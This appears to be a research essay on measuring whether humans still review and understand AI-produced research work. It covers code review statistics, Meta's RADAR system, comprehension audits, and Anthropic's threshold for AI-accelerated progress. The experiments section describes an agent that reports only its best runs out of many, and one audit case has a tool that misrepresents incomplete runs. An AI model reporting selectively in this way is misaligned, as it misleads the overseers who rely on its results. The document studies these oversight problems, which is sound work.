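The metric from Chan and colleagues that tracks defects by level of oversight could show how much human review helps. For code, defects should include reverts, incidents, and faults fixed by later changes. The company would also need to record how risky each change was.

Directly comparing the defect rates of reviewed and unreviewed changes gives a wrong estimate of the effect of review if people mainly review risky work. In the following invented example, human review halves the defect rate for both routine and risky changes.

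| | Reviewed changes | Defects | Unreviewed changes | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100 | 1 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Risky | 80 | 12 (15%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 820 | 22 (2.7%) |

In the bottom row, reviewed changes have more than twice the defect rate of unreviewed ones. A manager who saw only these totals might conclude that review is useless or even harmful.

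Real figures from Meta can be misread in the same way. AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code there, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that merges some changes without a human reviewer. One model estimates the risk of a change. A language model then reads the change and can accept it only if every edit is a type Meta considers safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

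RADAR has examined more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it examined were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes, and their rate of production incidents was a fiftieth as high.

Much of this difference may come from how the changes were selected. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be about a fourteenth of the flagged group's, whoever reviewed them. RADAR is restricted to lower-risk work, so the changes it reviews would have a low incident rate even if its review added nothing.

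Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and that counting reverts and incidents misses some kinds of harm. A more informative result is that the revert and incident rates stayed low after Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Experts also examined the incidents. They appear to have judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, but the brief footnote reporting this is not entirely clear.

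Comparing changes of similar risk, as in the first two rows of the invented table, removes only part of the bias, because engineers may ask for a review when a change worries them for reasons the risk score misses. The best remedy is for the company to sample changes that its rules allow to merge without human review, send a random half of them to a person for a full review, and compare the defects in the two halves afterwards.

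Reliably distinguishing a defect rate of 2% from one of 1% would take about 2,300 changes in each half. At 12 minutes each, reading 2,300 changes would take 460 hours. Together, the two halves would make up about a quarter of the changes that Anthropic merged on one day in early September. Someone would also have to search both halves equally hard for defects, because otherwise the half searched harder would appear to have more.

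This experiment would still miss subtle research errors unless the search included them. For those, the company would have to repeat analyses or plant errors, which takes more work per change but needs fewer changes.

### Experiments, data and training decisions

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count because a system already records every change. A company can also measure the share of other work that people review if it chooses suitable units.

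| Work | What to count | What the person examines | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Results that influence a decision | The setup, the logs and the raw results | The agent reports only its best runs |
| Training data | Additions and filters, weighted by the amount of data they affect | The rule and a random sample of what it keeps and removes | The sample misses rare faults |
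| Training decisions | Choices, weighted by the computing power they commit | The reasons for the choice and the alternatives | The person simply accepts an agent's recommendation |

For experiments, the main problem is deciding which runs to count. If an agent tries 1,000 variants of a training method and reports the five best, a researcher who checks all five has reviewed 100% of the reported results but only 0.5% of the runs. Even if none of the variants helps, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The researcher could therefore find no fault in the five reported results and still wrongly conclude that those variants help. A useful record would list every run, and the researcher would check how the agent chose which ones to report.

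Nobody can read all the data that goes into a large model, so reviewers must sample it. Someone who reads 300 random documents and finds no fault can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the documents are faulty. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 documents, or 500 hours at one minute each. A company should report how many documents reviewers read and how rare a fault they could have found, rather than the percentage of the data they read, which will always be close to zero.

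Training decisions, by contrast, are few, and each can commit a large share of a company's computing power. A person probably approves most of them already. The share that people approve may therefore be near 100% and stay there even as people contribute less and less to the decisions. To detect this, the company could record whether the person approving each decision rejected or changed any of the agent's recommendations, and whether they considered an alternative that the agent had not proposed.

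No AI company appears to publish the share of its experiments, data or training decisions that people review. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using the transcripts of agents' work to measure how often, and for how long, people inspect what agents produce. Anthropic and OpenAI already analyse such transcripts to count how often staff intervene, so they could probably produce a first estimate without collecting new data.

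## Tests of whether reviewers understand the work

Finding out whether reviewers understand the work they approve requires asking them to explain it, or to diagnose a problem in it, without AI help. Researchers have run such tests on programmers and students, and one group has proposed making them a routine part of AI development.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

People in any automated workplace can approve work they do not understand. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated what they could and left the operators to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

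Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who has only watched for months handles the controls like a beginner, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The automated plants of 1983 still had former manual operators, but nobody could expect the next generation to have the same skills.

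People cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this because, as Bainbridge put it, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer can likewise approve a pull request without noticing what is in it.

If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, nobody can check each decision as it happens, and the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. To understand the details, people would need a computer whose methods and pace they can follow, even if it is less efficient.

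Some of this does not apply to AI research. Code stays the same while someone reads it, and a reviewer can spend a day on a change, whereas a plant operator may have seconds. But the arguments about practice and speed apply almost unchanged. Senior researchers learned their field before agents did most of the work, and several now say publicly that they have stopped reading code or lost track of their own projects. New staff may never do the work by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

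Her paper is an argument and doesn't measure how quickly expertise fades. But Strauch, in a later paper named after hers, *Ironies of Automation*, credits her with foreseeing problems that have since led to incidents and accidents.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who use AI learn less from their work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write complete solutions. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

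Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used. They had to find errors, read code and explain concepts.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
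| Average time on the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Finished both tasks | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors met along the way (median) | 1 | 3 |

The quiz averages come from Anthropic's summary of the trial, which was part of the company's fellowship programme. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so it may be slightly smaller than the table suggests. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap (*p* = 0.01) but could easily explain the difference in time.

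The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill reviewers need most. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned this skill by running into more errors and fixing them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on what people asked the AI to do. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve people mostly had the AI write or fix their code, and their average scores by pattern ranged from 24% to 39%. The other twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain the code, and their averages ranged from 65% to 86%. Weighted by the number of people, the averages are 33% and 69%, so the second group did about as well as people without AI. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ask more questions may be better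 at learning anyway.

The trial is weaker evidence about experts working in their own field. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although many reported at least seven years of coding. AI users scored lower at every level of experience, but nobody in the trial had experience with Trio. A reviewer who has trained language models for ten years has subject knowledge that no participant had. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work that uses existing skills while slowing the growth of new ones.

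The result therefore applies best to junior staff who learn the field by directing agents, and to experts when an agent uses a method they don't know. Experts will see unfamiliar methods more often if agents start choosing the methods themselves.

The trial was also short. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and participants had no need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people less to do, but they did not test this.

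### Working code that its authors cannot explain

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested what students understood about their own code after building it with AI help. Fifty-four computer science students built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew beforehand that they would be asked questions about the code.

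Students who used the agent built more accurate games and finished sooner, but scored much lower on 12 questions about their code. When the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, although they started from better code. After adjusting for the difference in starting code, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse.

The accuracy of a student's finished game gave almost no indication of whether the student understood it. Students with stronger programming backgrounds understood their code better in both groups, which is encouraging for experts, but with the agent their code was no more accurate than that of weaker students. A manager who looked only at the finished games could not have told which students could find a fault in one.

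The size of the harm is less certain. Half of the questions tested recall of facts a reviewer can look up, such as which functions the code contained. The gap did not hold up on questions about how the game would behave if a piece of code changed, which are closer to what a reviewer has to work out.

Competitive programming provides larger but less controlled evidence. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces and linked them to supervised in-person contests that ban AI. People with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted work. Yao finds patterns consistent with the supervised contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice.

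Supervision matters because people told to work without AI may use it anyway. In the first pilot for the Trio trial, 35% of them did, and about 25% did in the second pilot despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by changing recruitment platforms and recording screens. An AI company that emailed its staff an unsupervised quiz could expect some of them to use AI too.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

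A company that tests its reviewers also has to decide how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the lowest level of understanding at which a person in a given role can still oversee AI-assisted work. People below it continue to approve things without providing real oversight.

Lin and colleagues divide this understanding into three abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. For someone overseeing AI research, they might look like this:

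- Verification is the ability to test a result instead of accepting it because it sounds right, for example by noticing that an agent compared two models on different data.
- Reconstruction is the ability to work out the reasoning again when something fails, such as why a training run used a particular filter and what depends on it.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when to stop and ask for help, for example because a key experiment is missing.

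People can meet the threshold without being able to do all the work by hand. For example, a programmer can forget a language's exact syntax and still know which conditions the program must always satisfy.

To check whether staff are above the threshold, Lin and colleagues propose testing them periodically without AI. Programmers might walk through a system's assumptions, trace the causes of a past incident, or explain their reasoning before extending some code. Planted errors can also test whether reviewers catch faults. If people fail, the organisation can change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

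Lin and colleagues do not say how to locate the threshold. They give no pass mark, time limit or number of questions, and describe the idea as "abstract by design" so that each field can fill in the details. They also present no data showing that a threshold exists. They argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly because AI covers for missing knowledge until something unusual happens. But a gradual loss of understanding would look just as sudden if nobody tested for it earlier.

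A company could look for a threshold by quizzing its reviewers, without aids, on the systems they oversee, then asking them to diagnose real faults from past incidents they had not worked on. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes.

| Quiz score | Faults diagnosed at company A | Faults diagnosed at company B |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 75% | 75% |
| 60–79% | 73% | 60% |
| 40–59% | 70% | 45% |
| 20–39% | 25% | 30% |

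Company A has something like a threshold at a score of about 40%, which it could use as its pass mark. At company B, missed faults rise at a roughly constant rate as understanding falls, so it has to set a pass mark by deciding how many missed faults it will accept.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues, whose study of open-source projects found that reviewers comment less per line of code, base an audit procedure for AI companies on unaided tests. In these comprehension audits, independent experts examine what people understand, whereas most other AI audits examine models or management processes.

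The auditors first choose a contribution, which is a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a new dataset, a change to the training method or a finished experiment, and it can include hundreds of pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, even the parts done by agents. Auditors can choose contributions at random, or look for ones that are important, novel or show signs of hasty review.

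The auditors then study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. If the team appears to understand the work or the risk is low, the auditors can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why. They can't drop audits of contributions chosen at random, because that would bias the sample.

The team gets notice only when the auditors schedule the meeting. The notice must be too short for people to learn what they should already know, but Bodkin and colleagues do not specify how many days that is. If the team misses the deadline, the work goes on hold until the meeting takes place.

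The meeting is like a thesis defence and lasts up to, say, ninety minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, though the depth they need varies. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work.

| Depth | Parts of the contribution |
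|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inner workings of the model; the root causes of its behaviour |

For each important question, at least one person on the team must have an adequate answer. If that person leaves the company, the people who build on the work have to learn what they knew, within about two months for important systems.

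The auditors give one of three grades. A team passes if it shows at least the minimum understanding throughout. It passes conditionally if it has a gap in a less critical area, or one caused by someone's departure, and it must then close the gap by a deadline. It fails if it has even one critical gap.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the gap in its understanding. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, so they have less reason to bluff.

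In a fictional case that Bodkin and colleagues produced with Claude, a team fails an auditor's test of how well it understands a tool it built. The tool trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. People reviewed every pull request, and the code passes all its tests. The team leader explains the design well and says the tool excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in those runs' missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore outrank finished ones, and nobody knows whether this has happened.

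In a second fictional case, an engineer sees a strange benchmark result, reruns the test, gets a normal score and reports only that score. When questioned, the engineer can list the possible causes but can't justify discarding the first run. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what happened. An audit can therefore pass work whose conclusions are wrong.

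### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a small sample of a company's research. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, a random one passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, all *n* audits pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of 25%, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, so the auditors have a just over 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits for other cases.

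| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

At a failure rate of 1%, auditors would need 459 random audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Random audits are therefore good for detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor for finding a few badly understood projects. To find those, auditors have to look for warning signs.

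The calculation assumes that audit outcomes are independent. Failures probably cluster, since a team that doesn't understand one of its projects may well not understand the others. Suppose a company has 20 equally productive teams, and five understand none of their work while the other 15 understand all of it. The failure rate is again 25%. If auditors pick 17 contributions at random from the whole company, the formula still works. If they do all 17 audits in one randomly chosen team, the chance of finding a failure is only 25%, and if they spread the audits across four randomly chosen teams, it is 72%. If they audit one contribution from each of 17 teams, they are certain to find a failure.

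Auditors will be tempted to concentrate on a few teams, because they have to learn about each part of the company before they can ask good questions. Seventeen audits in three or four teams would take less preparation than seventeen spread across more teams, but would provide much weaker evidence.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half of them, *p* falls from 25% to 12.5%, and a 99% chance of catching at least one failure takes 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors can also fail teams that understand their work. If they wrongly fail 3% of such teams, 17 audits of them have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and each false alarm would pause a release.

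One failed audit proves that the failure rate is above zero, but estimating the rate is much harder because many different rates could produce the same few failures. If four of 17 audits fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 7% to 50%. Even if all 17 pass, the true rate could be as high as 16%. Measuring a rate of 25% to within five percentage points would take about 290 audits.

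Changes over time are just as hard to detect. Reliably detecting a rise in the failure rate from 15% to 25% takes about 250 audits in each period. A company that does 17 audits a quarter can learn that it has a serious problem, but not whether the problem is slowly getting worse. Bodkin and colleagues suggest also counting minor gaps in understanding, which are more common and would show a trend sooner.

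### Objections to the audits

Comprehension audits need a lot of expert time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, the 290 audits needed to estimate a failure rate precisely would take some 13,000 hours. Full review would still take far more time than the pilot. At 12 minutes per change, reading a single day's merges at Anthropic in early September would take about three times as long as the pilot.

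The pause after a failure could cost far more than the audit. If the failed contribution is part of the code for training every model, most of the company's releases might have to wait. Managers would then have a strong reason to press for lenient grades. Bodkin and colleagues recognise this problem and want outside auditors whom the company does not choose. A review board would supervise these auditors, and the law would eventually require them.

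Contributors might also cram for the meeting. The short notice makes this harder, and follow-up questions can expose rehearsed answers, as in the case of the unfinished runs. The auditors also look for records of what people understood when they approved the work. These defences are reasonable but untested, and AI is good at tutoring people quickly. Some cramming would be welcome, since researchers who study their agents' work every week in case of an audit would gain the understanding the company wanted. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

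The auditors may also fall behind, which is a harder problem. They have to understand work that its own authors struggle with, and few people outside the AI companies have the necessary expertise. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI while preparing, but require them to justify every judgement from their own understanding. The pilot would also have auditors grade separately and aim for 90% agreement. Agreement would show that the grading rules are clear, but two auditors could also agree because they had relied on the same misleading AI summary. As agents' work gets more complex, 45 hours may no longer be enough, and an unfinished audit could easily be recorded as a pass.

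The audits expect only limited knowledge of a model's inner workings. A team has to explain how it filtered the training data, for example, but not exactly what the model learned from it. This answers the possible objection that failing a team for not understanding its model would be unfair, since nobody has ever fully understood large AI models. The limit makes the test fair, but some of the most dangerous faults may lie in what teams don't have to explain. Bodkin and colleagues also tie the limit to the industry's prevailing understanding of deep learning, so teams would have to explain less if researchers everywhere came to understand less.

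People who trust AI reviewers may see no need for humans to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should require human understanding until someone can make a strong case that AI review is safe enough without it. The audits would measure how much a company already depends on AI review, but they would not settle that dispute.

No AI company is known to have published the results of a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no real-world use of their method. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's plans for outside evaluators include testing what staff understand.

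If a first pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. To find out which, the auditors could give a few capable researchers from other teams an hour with the documents, then ask them the same questions. If these researchers also passed, the questions would not be testing the understanding that comes from having done the work.

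## Whether any indicator can serve as a tripwire

Bodkin and colleagues require a company to pause every release that depends on work that fails a comprehension audit. Most of the other indicators don't require any response, so a company can see its reading time per change fall from twelve minutes to two and carry on as before. Because a tripwire has to force a response, its measurement must meet a higher standard than one that is only plotted on a chart.

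### What a tripwire needs

Whoever sets the threshold has to fix the method of measurement at the same time. If the company can choose the index, the baseline and the break date after seeing the results, it can pick the ones that keep it below a threshold such as "twice as fast".

A company also has to get the number while there is still time to act. Suppose it needs 30 days to collect the data, 30 days to decide what they mean and 60 days to train extra reviewers. By the time the new reviewers start, the value that set off the alarm is four months old. If output doubles every four months, as at the invented company in the first section, the new reviewers face twice the work they were hired to do.

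A good tripwire is a number that is harder to fake than the problem is to fix. If a company can raise its review rate by having agents bundle unread changes, it may do that instead of hiring more reviewers.

Someone outside the company should judge whether the indicator has reached the tripwire threshold, because a company that loses money when that happens has a reason to interpret uncertain evidence in its own favor. The rule also has to state who must do what, by when, and what ends the obligation.

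The table grades the indicators on these five points. The last two columns describe current practice. "On paper" means researchers have proposed it but no company is known to use it.

| Indicator | Number fixed in advance | Time to act | Hard to game | Outside judge | Stated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks and time horizons | partly | yes | no | yes | no |
| Progress speedup | partly | no | partly | partly | partly |
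| Generation cycle time | partly | no | no | no | yes |
| Staff surveys | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Records of AI's share of the work | partly | partly | no | no | no |
| Review coverage, with reading time | yes | yes | partly | no | no |
| Comprehension audits | partly | partly | partly | on paper | on paper |

No indicator meets every requirement for a tripwire. Benchmark scores change early and outsiders can run the tests, but benchmarks saturate, and companies can train for them. The progress speedup changes too late because a model's index score reflects research its developers have already finished. METR (2026) made a related complaint about Anthropic's February risk report and recommended that the company publish other evidence that would give earlier warning.

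Review coverage works better as a tripwire than its reputation suggests. A company can set a required level of coverage and a minimum reading time, so the figure drops as soon as reviewers start to hurry. Coverage lacks an outside judge and a stated response to a breach, but a company or a legislature could add both without better measurement. Audits are only "partly" fixed because Bodkin and colleagues define a failure for a single contribution but don't limit how many failures a company may have.

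### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic has the most closely documented threshold of this kind, and the company has now crossed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It contains two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

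- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- The doubling must hold against the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also against the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- The doubling must plausibly be "substantially attributable" to AI doing research or engineering work, and not to more staff or computing power.
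- The trend, if it continued, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

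The two comparisons give different results in a case that Anthropic raises. Suppose discoveries are getting harder and progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI keeps it constant. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but progress is no faster than before. This does not count under the July revision, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the trend might continue unchanged. The exclusion is awkward for human review, because AI could be doing most of the research at a company far below the threshold.

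Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve its own attempts to break its safeguards. It also plans to publish its findings, subject to outside review. A second, more demanding list of measures for the whole industry includes a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic writes of these measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

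The policy does commit Anthropic to delaying development, but only in certain situations. One is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Another is when every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case and Anthropic cannot yet match them. With several companies close in capability and some of their safety work secret, Anthropic may never have the evidence that either situation requires.

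Publishing these reports has some value by itself. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But a duty to publish a report does not oblige a company to stop merging code that nobody understands.

### Who decides, and who can move the line

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer, both co-founders, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's members as financially disinterested trustees who can generally elect a majority of the board. The trust can request an outside review and has to approve the reviewers, but it does not decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

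METR, which takes no pay for its assessments, comes closest to an outside judge. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations. It therefore meets Anthropic's own rule against reviewers with a financial interest in the company. But METR still needs the goodwill of the companies it assesses, because it can review little without access, and its findings are not binding on anyone.

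The company can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic first added one for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A complete rewrite in February 2026 measured the doubling against AI progress in 2018–2024. In April, Anthropic clarified the wording, acknowledging that readers could take it to mean either faster AI progress or more productive researchers. In July, it again revised the threshold, which it conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize".

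These revisions look like honest attempts to say what the company means, and some were improvements, but they also affect whether the threshold has been met. METR's speedup of 1.9 would be perhaps 3.5 against a baseline of 2022 and 2023, so the February wording would have been much easier to meet on speed alone. In a more worrying case, in October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. It had decided that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for such safeguards. That may have been right, but a threshold that a company can reconsider as its models approach it is weaker than a tripwire.

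### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. Over the next three months, Anthropic went from denying that AI had doubled its progress to declaring the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of Anthropic's share prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Position on the factor of two |
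|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | Central estimate just below 2; a value above 2 "seems plausible" |
| Late September | Report on Claude Opus 5.5 | A speedup of at least 1.5 |
| 26 October | First prospectus | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
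| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold; no current model exceeds it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 6 November | Cotra's article | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
| 9 November | Report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is "uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

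The public and private versions of the August report differed more in tone than in numbers. Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was accurate, since its central estimate was just below 2. But Anthropic did not disclose that it considered a value of two or more plausible, and outsiders learned this only in November. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

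METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR derived a figure of 1.97 from the private report, but according to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. "Plausibly crossed" therefore meant a serious possibility that most of them considered less likely than not.

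The next day, Cotra went further. She compared METR's assessment of the pace in October with the text of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met both conditions she lists, a doubled pace and AI as a plausible cause. Four days later, Anthropic agreed with her about the result but said it had made its determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the report on Mythos 5.2, since the report concerns a single model and the determination concerns the direction of the company's research.

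Allowing expectations to count is sensible because it gives more time to act. In the same filing, Anthropic admits that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and since 2 November it has acknowledged that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders now find the rule much harder to check, because it can rest on a forecast instead of a measurement. The filing does not name the future models, the expected acceleration or the date, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing its forecasts for future models.

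Anthropic did not visibly stop any work when it crossed the threshold. The company is "evaluating the implications" and promises further reports, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision. The policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports on any model that crosses the threshold, but it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet, because Anthropic based its determination on models it expects to build. The 14-day restriction on capabilities research and the postponed training run are real constraints, but the policy does not tie them to the threshold.

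### Is 1.9 more than 2?

METR's main estimate of the speedup, based on the growth of Anthropic's capabilities index, was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. The interval contains 2x, so the data neither establish nor exclude a doubling.

Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, so suppose that the logarithm of the true speedup follows a normal distribution centred on ln 1.9. The 95% interval of a normal distribution is 2 × 1.96 standard deviations wide, which gives a standard deviation of

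σ = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.159.

A speedup of 2 is then (ln 2 − ln 1.9)/σ ≈ 0.32 standard deviations above the centre, so there is about a 37% chance of a higher speedup.

This calculation treats a confidence interval as if it described the probability of the true value, which is reasonable only for someone with no prior opinion about the speedup. It also assumes the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, although the published interval extends further up than down. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or statistical method. Other assumptions give very different answers.

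| Assumption | Probability that the speedup exceeds 2 |
|---|---|
| Centre at 1.9 | 37% |
| Centre at 2.05, the middle of the interval on the logarithmic scale | 56% |
| Centre at 1.9, but the fastest earlier stretch was 10% faster than METR's baseline | 18% |
| Centre at 1.9, combined with a sceptical prior (centre 1.4, σ = 0.3) | 20% |
| Centre at 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, with the same σ | 1% |

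The third row matters because METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch. If that stretch falls within the same period, it must be at least as fast as the average. A hypothetical stretch 10% faster than the average would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.7.

These probabilities don't cover the other conditions, such as whether AI caused the speedup. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. The policy requires only that a substantial AI contribution be plausible, and METR's guess of 80% easily meets that standard. The policy does not specify how sure Anthropic must be of the doubling itself.

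The missing level of confidence matters as much as the number 2. With the same σ, a rule that acts once the probability of a doubling reaches a given level would trip at these estimates:

| Probability required | Estimate that trips the rule |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.63 |
| 25% | 1.80 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 95% | 2.60 |

An estimate of 1.9 trips the first two rules but not the other two. If the estimate rose by 5% a month, the rule with a 10% threshold would trip about nine and a half months before the one with a 95% threshold. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release four model generations in that time.

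Which level makes sense depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *F* be the cost of responding when there was no need and *M* the cost of failing to respond when there was. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of a crossing exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as responding needlessly, the company should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. At 37%, it should act unless a needless response would do more than about 60% as much harm as a missed crossing. Extra logging or a month of outside audits clearly passes this test. A pause of several months might not, particularly if competitors carry on, because the company would bear most of the burden and remove only part of the risk.

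A company can therefore set different responses for different levels of confidence in the same number. It could begin the outside audits at 10%, stop giving agents new permissions at 50%, and halt training runs at 95%. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding measures. Its experience this autumn is a good reason to do so, because a 37% chance could not support a declaration but was still high enough to need a response.

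### Other thresholds for automated research

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has one threshold for acceleration and one for replacing researchers. A model reaches the first if it could substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. For each threshold, the framework recommends a level of security against theft of the model.

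Whether AI has doubled a company's progress depends heavily on the baseline. The baseline in Google DeepMind's example of a doubling includes several years before the faster trend that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so a company could meet that example well before it met Anthropic's. Two companies progressing at the same speed could therefore truthfully give opposite answers. OpenAI's threshold, a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, is a third standard.

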